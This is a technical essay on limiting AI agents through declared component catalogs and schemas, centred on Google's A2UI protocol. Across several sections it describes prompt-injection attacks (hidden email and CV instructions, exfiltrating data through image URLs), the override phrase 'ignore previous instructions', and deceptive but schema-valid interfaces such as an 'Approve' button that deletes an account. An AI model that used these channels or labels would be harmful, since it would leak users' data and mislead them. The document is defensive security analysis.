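# Constraining AI agents with declared schemas and capability-based security

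## What is being restricted, and against which attackers?

A declared-vocabulary protocol lets an AI agent act inside an application, or draw on its screen, only by naming items from a list the application's developers wrote beforehand. The list might include a Button, a TextField, a date picker and an event named confirm_booking. To offer a restaurant booking, the agent sends a short structured message naming those items, and the application draws the form with its own code. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) announced one such protocol, A2UI (Agent to UI), as an open-source project and put security first among its design principles. The security benefit of the restriction depends on what an agent could do without it and on who might misuse the agent.

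### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. For security, it is more useful to describe an agent mechanically, as a language model that runs in a loop, reads data, and produces messages that cause actions or draw interfaces.

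The model only produces text or similar output, and it acts through tool calls. A tool call is output in an agreed format that names a function and gives its arguments, for instance send_email with an address and a body. Ordinary software outside the model parses the call, runs the function, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Every effect an agent has on the world therefore passes through code outside the model, and developers can put restrictions there.

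An agent's prompt combines the developers' instructions, the user's request, and whatever the agent has fetched, such as emails, web pages, and the results of earlier tool calls. Prompt injection is hostile text in the prompt that the agent treats as an instruction. The user may type this text (direct injection), or an attacker with no access to the system may plant it where the agent will later read it (indirect injection). The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions for the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker.

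Web developers met a similar problem decades ago in SQL injection, where text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. They can prevent it with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and passes the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine can never interpret that text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the text so far, and nothing in that process marks which parts of the text are commands and which are material to work on. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the model bases its prediction on both instructions.

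To defend against prompt injection, developers can train a model to give priority to some instructions, mark external text, or run a second model that looks for attacks. David C regards these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it, and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) similarly argue in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that current models do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy of older security writing, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. He advises designers to assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. On that assumption, the range of messages the agent can send and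 what each can trigger matter more than how well the model behaves.

### What an agent may send

At one extreme, the agent sends code. An agent that returns HTML and JavaScript can build any interface a web page can contain, and can also attempt anything a script can do. Applications have usually put such output in a sandboxed iframe, which the browser isolates from the rest of the page. Only the sandbox limits harm, since the language itself excludes very little. Google objects that this arrangement is heavy, rarely matches the look of the surrounding application, and complicates the security boundaries.

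Free text is often not a safe alternative, because the danger depends on the code that displays it. Many chat applications turn an agent's text into formatted output, including links and images. Díaz and colleagues describe an attack in which injected instructions lead the agent to write an image address containing private data. When the application fetches the image, the request carries the data to the attacker's server. If the application inserts the text into a web page without neutralising any markup in it, the text can also run as script, a flaw known as cross-site scripting.

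Declared messages lie between these. In the booking example that A2UI's developers use, the agent names a Text component for the title, a DateTimeInput for the date, and a Button whose action is confirm_booking. Four parts of such a system need names:

- The host is the application that owns the screen and the user's session, and decides what the agent's messages may do.
- The schema is a machine-checkable description of which messages are well formed: the names they may use, the fields they must have, the type of each value.
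- The catalog is the declared list of components and functions that the agent may name, each with its own schema.
- The renderer is the host's code that turns a valid message into visible components and runs the functions it names.

The list fixes the names but leaves many of the values open. A Text component accepts any string, so a declared message can still carry a false statement or a misleading label. Catalogs can also include functions, and A2UI's *Catalogs* describes some that run on the user's device, such as openUrl, which opens a web address. The message contains no program, but it determines which of the host's programs run and with what arguments. Security therefore depends on the set of reachable effects, meaning everything the host could do in response to any message that passes the schema. A catalog with only a Text component allows very few effects. Adding a function that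 transfers money makes the catalog far more dangerous, even though it may add only about one line.

### Three ways a harmful message can arise

The agent may be malicious. Protocols such as A2UI exist largely because the agent often runs on a different server or under the control of a different organisation, and the host receives only its messages. The host cannot inspect the model or its instructions, or even establish that a model wrote the message. A malicious operator can write messages by hand and keep adjusting them until one works. The operator can also remove any check that runs on the agent's own server, so the check has to run in the host.

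A prompt injection may also compromise an honest agent. Here the attacker controls only some text and has to get a harmful message out of a model trained to resist such attacks. This makes the attack harder, but designers should not rely on that, for the reasons above. *AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026), a study of attacks on agent-generated interfaces, lists other ways to deliver a harmful message: a compromised plugin, a poisoned tool response, or interception of traffic on an internal connection. An attacker who intercepts traffic does not need to manipulate the model and, from the host's side, is in the same position as a malicious operator.

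Harm can also occur without an attacker, when the model makes a mistake or pursues the wrong aim unprompted. Díaz and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update". The agent picks the wrong Mike and sends him confidential material. They also describe an agent that misunderstands what a button on a complicated website does and buys something by accident. A filter that searches incoming text for hostile instructions can't catch these errors, because the text contains no such instructions.

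Some defences cover more of these threats than others. Screening the agent's input helps only against injection. A better-trained model should help against injection and error, but not against an operator who does not want a well-behaved model. If the host limits what any message can do, the limit applies in all three cases, because it does not depend on why the message was sent. This is the main attraction of a declared vocabulary, and the reason to be exact about what the limit covers.

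### Guarantees and lowered odds

R is the set of reachable effects, and S is the set of effects that the host's developers are prepared to accept. A security guarantee is the claim that R ⊆ S, meaning that for every message the model could produce and every state the host could be in, the host's response has only effects in S. The claim involves no probability and no assumption about the model, so if it is true, it stays true when the model is replaced with a worse or hostile one.

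Other defences lower an attack's success rate. Suppose a classifier cuts the success rate of some family of injections from 30 per cent to 1 per cent. A user who meets one such attack is much safer, but an attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts still has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also adapt between attempts, so the tested rate may not hold for their later attacks. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own model-based defences, which they say cannot provide absolute guarantees and are inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

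The distinction between guarantees and lowered odds only partly matches the one between ordinary deterministic software and machine learning. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" is deterministic, but it guarantees only the absence of that phrase. David C warns against relying on such filters because an attacker can rephrase the instruction in endless ways.

The same caution applies to stronger rules. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a policy engine, a program outside the model that inspects each action before it happens. It blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. Prompt injection can't override these rules. But if that is the whole policy, an agent can make repeated $99 purchases without the user being asked, because the policy limits the size of each purchase but not the total. A rule can also be too blunt.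 Sending an email after reading a document may be what the user asked for, or it may be theft of the document, and it is difficult to distinguish the two with a simple fixed rule. For this reason Díaz and colleagues, like the Frontier Model Forum, recommend combining fixed limits with model-based defences. That seems like sound engineering advice, as long as nobody assumes that model-based defences provide the same guarantees as fixed limits.

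Every guarantee also depends on the trusted computing base, which is all the code and configuration that must be correct for a security claim to hold. In a declared-vocabulary system, this includes the program that checks messages against the schema, the catalog, the renderer, every function the catalog lists, and the host's handlers for events such as confirm_booking, along with the browser or operating system underneath. The design is meant to keep the agent outside this base. Nothing checks the renderer while it runs, so the claim fails if the renderer is wrong. Developers can connect their own existing components to A2UI, but according to its project page, doing so "places security firmly in the developer's hands".

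### The dispute over catalogs

A2UI's developers describe the protocol's messages as declarative data rather than code. An agent uses these messages to request components from the host's trusted catalog, and the developers' introduction to the protocol concludes: "No code execution risk." Google's announcement is more careful and presents the catalog as a way to reduce the risk of interface injection and other vulnerabilities.

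The strong claim is correct if it means only that the protocol gives the agent no field in which to send a program for the host to run. This removes a class of attack that an application displaying arbitrary HTML has to contain by other means. The wider claim, that no valid message can cause code of the agent's choosing to run, has already failed once. *CVE-2026-10032 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in A2UI's own web library that let a malicious agent run JavaScript when a user clicked a button. The flaw was in the code behind openUrl, which is part of the trusted computing base.

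Uddin and Hajira raise a different objection, which would apply even if the renderer had no bugs. A message can satisfy every structural rule and still trick the person who sees it. In one of their examples, an agent's approval screen shows a button labeled "Approve" whose action is delete_account. In another, a booking form gains extra fields for a password and a corporate email address, and looks to the user like a normal checkout page. Each component is legitimate and each value has the right type. Uddin and Hajira acknowledge that they generated their interfaces synthetically and tested nothing on traffic from a working agent system, so their examples tell us little about how often such attacks happen. But a single counterexample is enough to show that a valid message is not necessarily harmless.

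A2UI's developers could agree, because their promise covers code execution and not whether labels are honest. The damage the deceptive button can do also depends on whether the host's developers wrote code to handle delete_account. If they didn't, the button does nothing, but if they did, the schema lets the agent put any label on a button that deletes an account.

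## How does an agent build an interface from a declared catalog?

Whether an agent can attach delete_account to a button labelled "Approve" depends on who decides each part of the message describing the button. The examples here use version 1.0 of A2UI, a protocol whose developers publish the complete message format. Google announced the project in December 2025, and *A2UI 1.0* (Motwani, 2026) announced the protocol's first stable version on 11 November 2026.

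### Agreeing on a catalog

The host and the agent must first agree on a catalog. The renderer sends the agent a list of catalog IDs, `supportedCatalogIds`, and the agent picks from the list, or sends no interface if it supports none of them. A catalog ID is a string that developers usually write like a web address so that two companies don't choose the same one, but nothing has to exist at that address. According to A2UI's documentation, both sides work from the same catalog document. The agent's software uses it to write instructions for the model and to check outgoing messages. The host's software pairs each component schema with the code that draws the component.

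The renderer sends the list to the agent in the metadata of their connection. One common connection is A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol for passing messages to and between agents. Under A2UI's *v1.0 A2A Extension*, the renderer attaches its list to each message, and the agent must not answer with an interface if the list is missing. The host can therefore withdraw permission for a single turn by leaving the list out. But a malicious agent operator can ignore this rule, so the host must also discard any interface it did not permit.

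Developers on the agent's side can narrow the catalog further. A2UI's *Glossary* describes catalog transformers, which remove components or functions before the model sees the catalog. A guest mode, for example, might keep text and display cards but drop form inputs. This helps when an honest agent's model makes a mistake or follows an injected instruction. But the transformer runs on the agent's side, so a host that wants to give guests fewer components should advertise a smaller catalog and enforce it in the renderer.

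### A booking form, message by message

The following messages adapt the restaurant example from A2UI's documentation. They shorten the catalog ID to "basic-v1".

```json
{"version": "1.0", "createSurface": {
  "surfaceId": "booking", "catalogId": "basic-v1"}}

{"version": "1.0", "updateComponents": {
  "surfaceId": "booking",
  "components": [
    {"id": "root", "component": "Column",
     "children": ["title", "date", "confirm"]},
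    {"id": "title", "component": "Text", "text": "Book your table"},
    {"id": "date", "component": "DateTimeInput",
     "value": {"@path": "/booking/date"},
     "enableDate": true, "enableTime": true},
    {"id": "confirm", "component": "Button", "child": "confirm_label",
     "action": {"event": {"name": "confirm_booking",
       "context": {"date": {"@path": "/booking/date"}}}}},
    {"id": "confirm_label", "component": "Text", "text": "Confirm"}
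  ]}}

{"version": "1.0", "updateDataModel": {
  "surfaceId": "booking", "path": "/booking",
  "value": {"date": "2026-12-16T19:00:00Z"}}}
```

The createSurface message opens a surface, an area of the screen that the agent fills and the renderer manages. The updateComponents message supplies the components as a flat list. The Column named root lists its three children by ID, and the renderer follows these IDs to build the tree. A flat list suits a language model, which produces its output piece by piece, because the components can arrive in any order. The renderer can start drawing once it has the root and fill in the rest later.

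The updateDataModel message puts a date into the surface's data model, a store of values that both the agent and the renderer can change. The date field contains the path /booking/date rather than the date itself, and the renderer shows whatever value is stored there. If the user picks another date, the renderer changes the stored value immediately, but typing or picking a value does not by itself send an event to the agent.

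Suppose the user moves the booking to the 17th and clicks the button. The renderer looks up the path in the button's context and sends this event:

```json
{"version": "1.0", "action": {
  "name": "confirm_booking", "surfaceId": "booking",
  "sourceComponentId": "confirm",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-10T09:30:00Z",
  "context": {"date": "2026-12-17T19:00:00Z"}}}
```

The agent can now make the booking, then either replace the form with a confirmation or send deleteSurface to remove the form. Version 1.0 also lets an agent put the components and initial data inside createSurface, so the whole form can arrive in one message.

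If an agent sends several messages together and one is invalid, the renderer must still process the others. For example, if an agent puts a warning in one message and the button it explains in another, the renderer may reject the warning but still show the button. The host therefore can't assume that a batch appears either completely or not at all.

### Who chose each field

The host fixes fewer of the values in this exchange than the phrase "declared vocabulary" might suggest.

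| Part of the exchange | Who chose it | What limits the choice |
|---|---|---|
| supportedCatalogIds | Host | The catalogs its renderer implements |
| catalogId | Agent | The host's advertised list |
| surfaceId | Agent | No existing surface may have the same ID |
| Component IDs and their arrangement | Agent | The catalog's placement rules, if it has any |
| Column, Text, DateTimeInput, Button | Agent | The component types in the catalog |
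| Fonts, colours, spacing | Host | The host's own design |
| "Book your table" and "Confirm" | Agent | Any string will do |
| The date first shown | Agent | The type that the component accepts |
| The date after editing | User | The agent can overwrite it |
| confirm_booking | Agent | Any string will do |
| Which values the event carries | Agent | Literal values or paths in the data model |
| sourceComponentId and timestamp in the event | Renderer | It copies the ID and adds the time |

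A2UI's basic catalog declares that a Button can send an event, but it does not list the events a button may send. The AI defines the event's name when it generates the component, according to the documentation for Flutter, Google's cross-platform interface toolkit. The event's effect depends on which program, if any, responds to that name.

That program normally runs on the agent's server, because A2UI sends events to the agent. In AG2, a framework for building agents, for example, the developer writes a function, such as schedule_posts, and registers it as an action. If the model draws a button whose event has the same name, a click runs the function on the server, with the event's context as its arguments. The registered functions then form the closed list of actions that the catalog lacks. A host could instead fix the event name by offering a more specific component, such as a booking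 form whose code always sends confirm_booking.

The context a handler receives also doesn't show who chose a value. The date in the example came from the user, but an agent could have written a fixed date into the button and shown another one in the date field. It could also have sent a new updateDataModel message after the user chose a date, and the field would have changed to match. In version 1.0, an event can include a userMessage, a readable description of what the user did, such as "Submitted order #123". The agent supplies this description too, so a program would be wrong to treat it as the user's own words.

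The agent can attach validation rules to components, such as one that keeps the button disabled until there is a date. According to A2UI's guide to actions, these rules help the user complete the form and do not replace checks on the server. Server checks also matter for security, because the agent writes the rules and can leave them out.

The agent also sets the sendDataModel field, which affects how much data it receives with the event. If the field is true, the renderer attaches the surface's entire data model to every message it sends to the agent that created the surface. Clicking Confirm would then send the contents of every bound field on the form, even though the button's context includes only the date.

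In the announcement, Motwani promises developers that agents "place and configure only the components you register". This is accurate for the component types, but configuring a component includes setting all the labels, values and event names in the table, which carry most of an interface's meaning.

### Display and action in the basic catalog

A2UI's developers publish a basic catalog that hosts can adopt, extend or replace. The current documentation lists 18 components and 14 functions. Seven components arrange the screen (Row, Column, List, Card, Tabs, Modal, Divider), five present content (Text, Image, Icon, Video, AudioPlayer), and six take input (Button, TextField, CheckBox, ChoicePicker, Slider, DateTimeInput).

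Thirteen of the functions only calculate a result. They format strings, numbers, currencies and dates, choose a plural form, test whether a value meets a condition, or combine the results of those tests. Only openUrl has an effect outside the surface.

The components are harder to sort. Row and Column only affect the layout, and an Icon comes from a predefined list. But an Image, Video or AudioPlayer loads its content from an address in the message, so displaying an image may require the host to contact a server the agent chose, without waiting for a click. The image attack that Díaz and colleagues described could exploit this request. A host that wants a catalog only for display should therefore restrict where media can come from, as well as leaving out openUrl. Text also needs some care because it accepts simple Markdown, and what a Text component can do depends on how the renderer handles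 links and images in that Markdown.

Input components write to the surface's data model, which is harmless until something reads the data. A Button can either send an event to the agent or run a function in the host. According to A2UI's guide to actions, the agent is not notified when a Button runs a host function, so the host must keep any record of which links users opened.

Version 1.0 adds the setting requiresUserActivation to openUrl's catalog entry, so the renderer may run the function only in response to a user gesture such as a click. The renderer must refuse if the agent calls openUrl directly or places it somewhere the renderer evaluates automatically, such as the text of a label. The agent still chooses the address and the words on the button. A click requirement alone would not have stopped the attack that used the openUrl flaw in A2UI's web library, because that attack already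 needed a click.

### How the vocabulary has grown

The earliest public version of A2UI, v0.8, dates from late 2025 and was designed for models whose output can be forced into a fixed structure. Version 0.9 instead puts the schema and examples in the model's prompt. The A2UI (2025) draft of v0.9 lists richer catalogs as an advantage of this change and more complicated checking afterwards as its main disadvantage, because the model can produce messages that break the schema.

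In July 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported that v0.9.1 was the production release and v1.0 a release candidate. Version 1.0 is now stable, but not all hosts have moved to it. Motwani lists the Android renderer as still on v0.9.1. A Chinese technology news report, 凤凰网科技's *谷歌AI新协议正式发布，字节跳动已提前布局* (2026), says that Gemini Enterprise, Google's agent platform for companies, also uses v0.9.1, and that ByteDance's Lynx framework uses v0.9. The version affects security because several additions in 1.0 give the agent new authority.

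#### Functions that run in the host

According to InfoQ, v0.9 added functions defined by the client. Before that, an agent could describe components and wait for events. With functions, it can also make the host run its own code, with arguments the agent chooses, when the renderer calculates a displayed value or checks an input, or when the user clicks. The host's developers authorise this by putting a function in the catalog and supplying its code, so they need to consider every argument the schema permits.

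#### Direct calls from the agent

In v0.9.1, a function runs only as part of an interface. Version 1.0 adds callRendererFunction, a message the agent sends to ask the host to run a function immediately, even if no surface is open and the user has done nothing. A2UI's documentation suggests using it, for example, to save a boarding pass, display a notification or trigger device feedback.

The agent also learns from the call, because the renderer must always send back a response. In an example from the A2UI (2025) specification for v1.0, the agent calls getScreenResolution and receives the screen's dimensions. A function that changes nothing can therefore still reveal information. Under the specification, the call runs with an empty data model, which limits this somewhat because the call's arguments cannot use paths to collect what the user has typed on an open form.

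The allowedCallers setting in each function's catalog entry controls who may call the function. The default, rendererOnly, blocks direct calls from the agent, so a developer who forgets the setting gets the safer behaviour. To permit these calls, the host's developers must change the setting to agentOnly or rendererOrAgent. When a function is called, the renderer checks the setting in the active catalog and rejects the call if it isn't allowed. According to A2UI's *Evolution Guide v0.9.1 → v1.0*, messages may not include the setting. Otherwise, an agent could claim its own permission.

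#### Names the renderer does not know

Function calls in 1.0 can also go from the host to the agent. When a component calls a function that the renderer can't find locally, the renderer treats the function as one on the agent's server. It sends the name and arguments there in a callAgentFunction message and uses the result in the interface. The booking form could use this to check whether the restaurant has a table on the chosen date before the user clicks Confirm.

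This makes the vocabulary less closed. The catalog still determines which functions run in the host, but no longer limits which function names the host will accept in an interface and forward. The change also allows data to reach the agent earlier. In v0.9.1, functions ran only on the renderer, and events reported user interactions to the agent. In 1.0, the renderer can call an agent-side function while checking an input. If the arguments include a path to that input, its contents can reach the agent before the user submits anything.

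This could easily happen with one of the specification's own examples, in which a form has a rule that passes the card number at /payment/cardNumber to a function named validateCreditCard. If the host has registered a function with that name, the check runs locally. Otherwise, including when the name is misspelt, the routing rule sends the card number to the agent.

The routing rule doesn't require anyone at the host to approve each name. Host developers who want that control have to add it, for example by having the renderer forward only names they have reviewed. The agent's operators separately decide which functions to offer. They should check the arguments on arrival, because someone who controls a client can send any callAgentFunction message.

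#### Several catalogs on one surface

In v0.9.1, the agent chose one catalog for each surface and could not change it without deleting the surface. In v1.0, the agent can mark an individual component or function call with another catalog's ID. A2UI's documentation gives the example of a sales dashboard that uses the basic catalog for its layout and title and a separate catalog for a bar chart.

By advertising catalogs, the host authorises the agent to combine any of them. This gives the agent no component that it couldn't already use on a separate surface, but new combinations can matter. A bank might keep its payment components in a catalog with no free text, so that an agent can't write anything beside a payment button. If the bank also advertises the basic catalog, the agent can place a Text component beside the button.

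Version 1.0 provides placement rules that can prevent this. A catalog can use allowedParents and allowedChildren to limit which components may go inside others. The bank could require its payment panel to be the top component on a surface and to contain only payment components. The agent could still try to open a second surface with misleading text, so the host must also decide where surfaces may appear on the screen.

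The protocol requires the renderer to reject a component if neither the component nor the surface specifies a catalog ID, even if the host advertised only one catalog. This prevents a name such as Button from silently changing meaning when the host adds a second catalog.

#### Catalogs supplied inline

The host can send a complete catalog definition with its list of capabilities, instead of an ID for a catalog the agent already knows. These inline catalogs let a host describe components to an agent that has never seen them. They existed before version 1.0, but the agent can now mix them with other catalogs. The host writes the definition and must supply the code for anything that runs locally, so an agent cannot use this feature to add components or functions to the host.

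The risk is greater for the agent. A catalog can include instructions in Markdown, and A2UI's agent software adds them to the model's system prompt, which normally contains the developers' own directions. A malicious host could use an inline catalog to inject instructions there. The agent's operator must therefore allow inline catalogs by turning on acceptsInlineCatalogs, which is off by default. An operator who turns it on for unfamiliar hosts should treat the catalog's instructions like any other outside text.

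#### Extension data

Version 1.0 also lets messages carry extensions, which hold information that the schema does not define. A renderer must ignore extensions it does not recognise instead of rejecting the message. An extension gives the agent no new authority until the host's developers write code that acts on it. The specification mentions access policies as a possible use, but an agent that supplies its own policy could use it to give itself permission. The host should therefore accept such a policy only as a further restriction, or verify that it came from someone entitled to grant access.

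### Adaptive Cards and Portal UX Agent

The basic arrangement is older than current AI agents. With Adaptive Cards, a format Microsoft introduced in 2017, a bot or service describes a card in JSON, and the receiving application draws it in its own style. A card can contain text, images and inputs, including a date field. Its actions include Action.OpenUrl, which opens a URL, and Action.Submit, which sends the user's inputs back to the service. The booking form would look much the same in this format, and the service would still write the labels. The main difference is that Microsoft defines a common set of elements for Adaptive Cards, whereas A2UI expects most hosts to define their own catalogs.

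Portal UX Agent, an academic design from 2025, divides the work similarly for web portals. A language model turns a plain-language request into a structured composition that specifies a layout template and the components to put in it. Software checks the composition against a schema, and a renderer assembles the page from components that developers have vetted. The renderer always produces the same page from the same composition, so developers can reproduce a faulty page from its composition and test the renderer without running the model. A2UI offers some of the same benefit for a fixed set of messages, but its interfaces can change as new messages arrive and, in version 1.0, can also depend on answers from agent-side functions. To reproduce what a user saw, a developer would need the whole exchange, including the user's input and the order in which the answers came back.

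## What does checking output against a schema guarantee?

A2UI and Portal UX Agent both place a schema check between the model and the renderer. The software that runs the model can enforce a schema by blocking invalid text as the model writes it, or the host can check the finished message and reject it if it breaks a rule.

### Blocking invalid tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding blocks every token that could not lead to schema-valid output. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the usual procedure as a loop. The decoder works out where the text so far stands in the schema, computes a mask of allowed tokens, applies the mask to the model's scores, and samples the next token. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and A is the set of allowed tokens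 at this step, the decoder samples from

q(t) = p(t) / Z if t is in A, and q(t) = 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of the tokens in A.

A Button in A2UI's basic catalog has an optional style field, `variant`, which can be `default`, `primary` or `borderless`. Suppose the model has just written `"variant": "` and the tokenizer splits `borderless` into "border" and "less". The probabilities below are invented.

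| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| danger | 0.40 | No | 0 |
| primary | 0.30 | Yes | 0.60 |
| default | 0.15 | Yes | 0.30 |
| border | 0.05 | Yes | 0.10 |
| All others | 0.10 | No | 0 |

The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.50, so the probability of each one doubles. If the decoder samples "border", the mask then permits only "less", followed by the closing quotation mark. If it samples "primary", the mask permits only the quotation mark. "danger", which the model gave the highest probability, can't appear.

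This protects the host only if the host controls the software that runs the model, and in A2UI that software is normally on the agent's server. A length limit can also cut a message off, leaving incomplete JSON even when the decoder has no bugs.

### Rejecting and repairing finished messages

With validation after generation, the model writes freely and a program checks the result. Suppose the Confirm button in the booking form arrives with the variant danger. The validator rejects the message and returns an error in the format that A2UI defines:

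```json
{"error": {
  "code": "VALIDATION_FAILED",
  "surfaceId": "booking",
  "path": "/components/3/variant",
  "message": "Expected default, primary or borderless"}}
```

The agent's software adds this error to the model's prompt, and the model tries again.

A2UI moved to this method in v0.9 to allow richer catalogs and to split the schema into separate files. According to the v0.9 specification, the method requires extra checking, including error handling that can find discrepancies and either fix them before rendering or ask the model for a correction. If software fixes a message, the host needs to validate the fixed version too, or the renderer will receive an unvalidated message.

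Because the schema is split into files, developers have another setting to get right. The general message schema refers to a placeholder, catalog.json, which they point at their own catalog. If they point it at the wrong file, the validator will work as designed but enforce the wrong list.

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) measured how often this kind of loop succeeds by running nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a three-stage question-answering pipeline, with a schema at each stage and up to three retries. Of 2,896 first attempts, 75.7 per cent were valid, and 948 of 973 runs eventually completed all three stages. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failed attempts, so the average is a poor guide to the other eight models.

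The most common failure was a trivial formatting error in which the model wrapped its JSON in Markdown code markers. But after Verma removed the markers, only 48 per cent of those outputs passed. The rest broke a second rule, usually a length limit, which was missing from the error sent back to the model. These were not interface schemas, so A2UI's rates may differ. The failure rate matters less for security, because a rejected message causes a delay or leaves the user without a form but never reaches the renderer.

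### The exact guarantee

If every message passes through the host's validator, and the validator never accepts an invalid message, then only valid messages reach the renderer, whatever the model does and however many times it tries. A validator that wrongly rejects some valid messages will annoy users, but the guarantee still holds.

Whether a message is valid can depend on earlier messages. In version 1.0 of A2UI, an agent may not create a surface with an ID that is already in use, and the placement rules apply to the whole tree of components, which several messages may have built. A validator that checks each message alone can't enforce these rules. Verma makes a similar point about checks that compare one field with another. Some of the checks in his pipeline had no JSON Schema equivalent, so application code must run them even when the decoder is constrained.

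The guarantee concerns messages, while users care about effects. Write effects(m, q) for everything the host does in response to message m when it is in state q, including anything that happens after a click. The set of reachable effects is then

R = the union of effects(m, q) over every m in V and every state q the host can be in.

Checking output against a schema limits which messages reach the host, but whether their effects are acceptable still depends on what the host does with them.

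Suppose a function called runCommand has a schema that requires exactly one field, command, of type string. A validator that enforces this schema perfectly will reject a message that misspells the field's name, but it will accept one that deletes all the user's files, because every shell command is a string. Here V is small and well defined in structure, but R contains nearly everything the computer can do. A showReceipt function that takes one of the user's own order numbers needs no stricter syntax, but the worst a valid call can do is show the wrong receipt.

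Most functions fall somewhere between these. A schema for transferMoney could restrict the payee to a list and cap each transfer at $100. That would rule out many harmful effects, but, as with the repeated $99 purchases, it can't limit the total.

### How much a field can carry

The type of a field limits how much information an attacker can put in it. A field with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits.

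| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Checkbox state | 2 | 1 |
| Choice among 8 options | 8 | 3 |
| Icon name from a draft of A2UI's basic catalog | 59 | 5.9 |
| String of 200 printable ASCII characters | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,314 |

A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits. An attacker who can only choose among eight options needs 18 choices to encode one card number, while a 200-character string can hold twelve full card numbers. An attacker can spread data over many messages, so the host must also limit how many the agent sends. A small field can still be dangerous, since one bit is enough to approve a payment.

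What the attacker gains also depends on where the field's content goes. Text on the user's screen leaks nothing to an outsider, but it can show the attacker's words to the user or to another model that reads the screen. A2UI's draft catalog excludes HTML, images and links from the Markdown in a Text component, but only in the field's description. The schema accepts any string, so the renderer has to enforce the restriction.

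URLs can carry data out. The address of an Image in the draft catalog is an ordinary string, and openUrl takes a string whose declared format is uri. In the version of JSON Schema that A2UI uses, validators don't enforce format by default, so developers have to turn the check on, as Geng and colleagues did in their experiments. Even then, the check covers only syntax. An address with a card number in its query string is a valid URI, as is one that begins with `javascript:`. A host could have the agent choose from registered images instead, which would cut the data the choice can carry from 1,300 bits to a handful.

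Data paths make it harder to see what a message will do. In an example from the version 1.0 specification, a button calls openUrl with the path /url in place of an address, so the message that creates the button contains no address to inspect. A later updateDataModel message can supply the address at that path, and that message's schema accepts a value of any type. For true-or-false fields, the specification states that schema validation happens on the message as written, before the renderer evaluates any expressions. Hosts should check the final value of an address when the function runs, because the schema check may have happened before the address existed.

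### When the check and the renderer read different messages

The guarantee assumes that the validator and the renderer agree on what a message contains. They can easily disagree about properties the schema doesn't mention, which JSON Schema allows unless the schema's author forbids them. A2UI forbids them in its components with a setting called unevaluatedProperties. The draft catalog allowed them in one object, the theme, and version 1.0 removed the theme properties. But some validation libraries predate unevaluatedProperties and may ignore it, so a host that uses one may accept properties the schema forbids.

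An extra field, one the schema doesn't define, has no effect until some code reads it. In its default mode, Verma's validator ignored extra fields and converted values between types where it could. That is fairly safe if the next program uses the object the validator built, which has no extra fields. But if the host validates the message and then forwards the original text, that text still contains the extra fields and the unconverted values.

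Catalog authors can also disable a check by accident. A2UI validators identify the fields that link one component to another by their type, ComponentId. If an author declares such a field as a plain string, the validator treats the ID as ordinary text and doesn't check that the component exists.

Duplicate keys cause a worse disagreement. The JSON standard recommends that the names in an object be unique but does not require it, and parsers differ in what they do with repeats. Suppose a host allows links only to its own help pages and receives these arguments:

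```json
{"url": "https://bank.example/help",
 "url": "https://attacker.example/"}
```

If the address checker keeps the first value and the renderer keeps the last, the checker approves the bank's page but the user's browser opens the attacker's page.

The CouchDB database had a flaw, fixed in 2017 (CVE-2017-12635), in which its two JSON parsers read duplicate keys differently. An ordinary user could submit a record that listed their roles twice, so that the validation code read an empty list and the code that granted access read the administrator role.

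Large numbers can cause a similar problem. JavaScript reads 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992, while many other languages keep every digit, so two programs could read the same account number differently. The remedy is to parse the message once, reject duplicates, and give the renderer the parsed object that passed validation. A host that has to forward the message as text should generate the text from that object.

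### Languages simple enough to check

Around 2011, the security researchers Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus developed a general argument, which they called language-theoretic security, from failures like CouchDB's. They treated the set of inputs a program accepts as a formal language. They argued that developers should define that language exactly, check that the whole input belongs to it before any other code uses the input, and keep the language simple enough to make this check possible. Many programs instead scatter their checks through the code that processes the input, so they act on input they have only partly checked.

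The case for simplicity is partly mathematical. For the most expressive languages, no program can decide whether every input is valid. Problems with parser agreement begin earlier. Context-free grammars describe nested structures such as matching brackets, and no algorithm can decide, for any two of them, whether they describe the same language. For a more restricted class, the deterministic context-free languages, an algorithm exists. A team that uses two parsers for a complicated format may therefore have no general method of proving that they agree, and testing can only find examples where they don't. (A formally verified parser deals with a different problem, whether one parser matches its own specification.)

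By this standard, a declared catalog is a large improvement on HTML and JavaScript. It is still more complex than its JSON looks, because A2UI's strings contain other languages: Markdown in Text, patterns in the regex function, web addresses, paths into the data model, and the expressions that formatString evaluates, such as `${formatDate(value:${/currentDate}, format:'yyyy-MM-dd')}`. To the schema, each of these is just a string, and another parser in the renderer interprets it. A cautious catalog designer could replace some of them with fixed choices, for example by offering a function that checks postcodes instead of one that accepts any pattern.

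A2UI also departs from the advice to recognise everything first. Because models produce output slowly, the renderer shows forms sooner by drawing before every component has arrived, and it skips references that turn out to be invalid. It can check each message before using it, but the user may see and click part of an interface before the rest exists.

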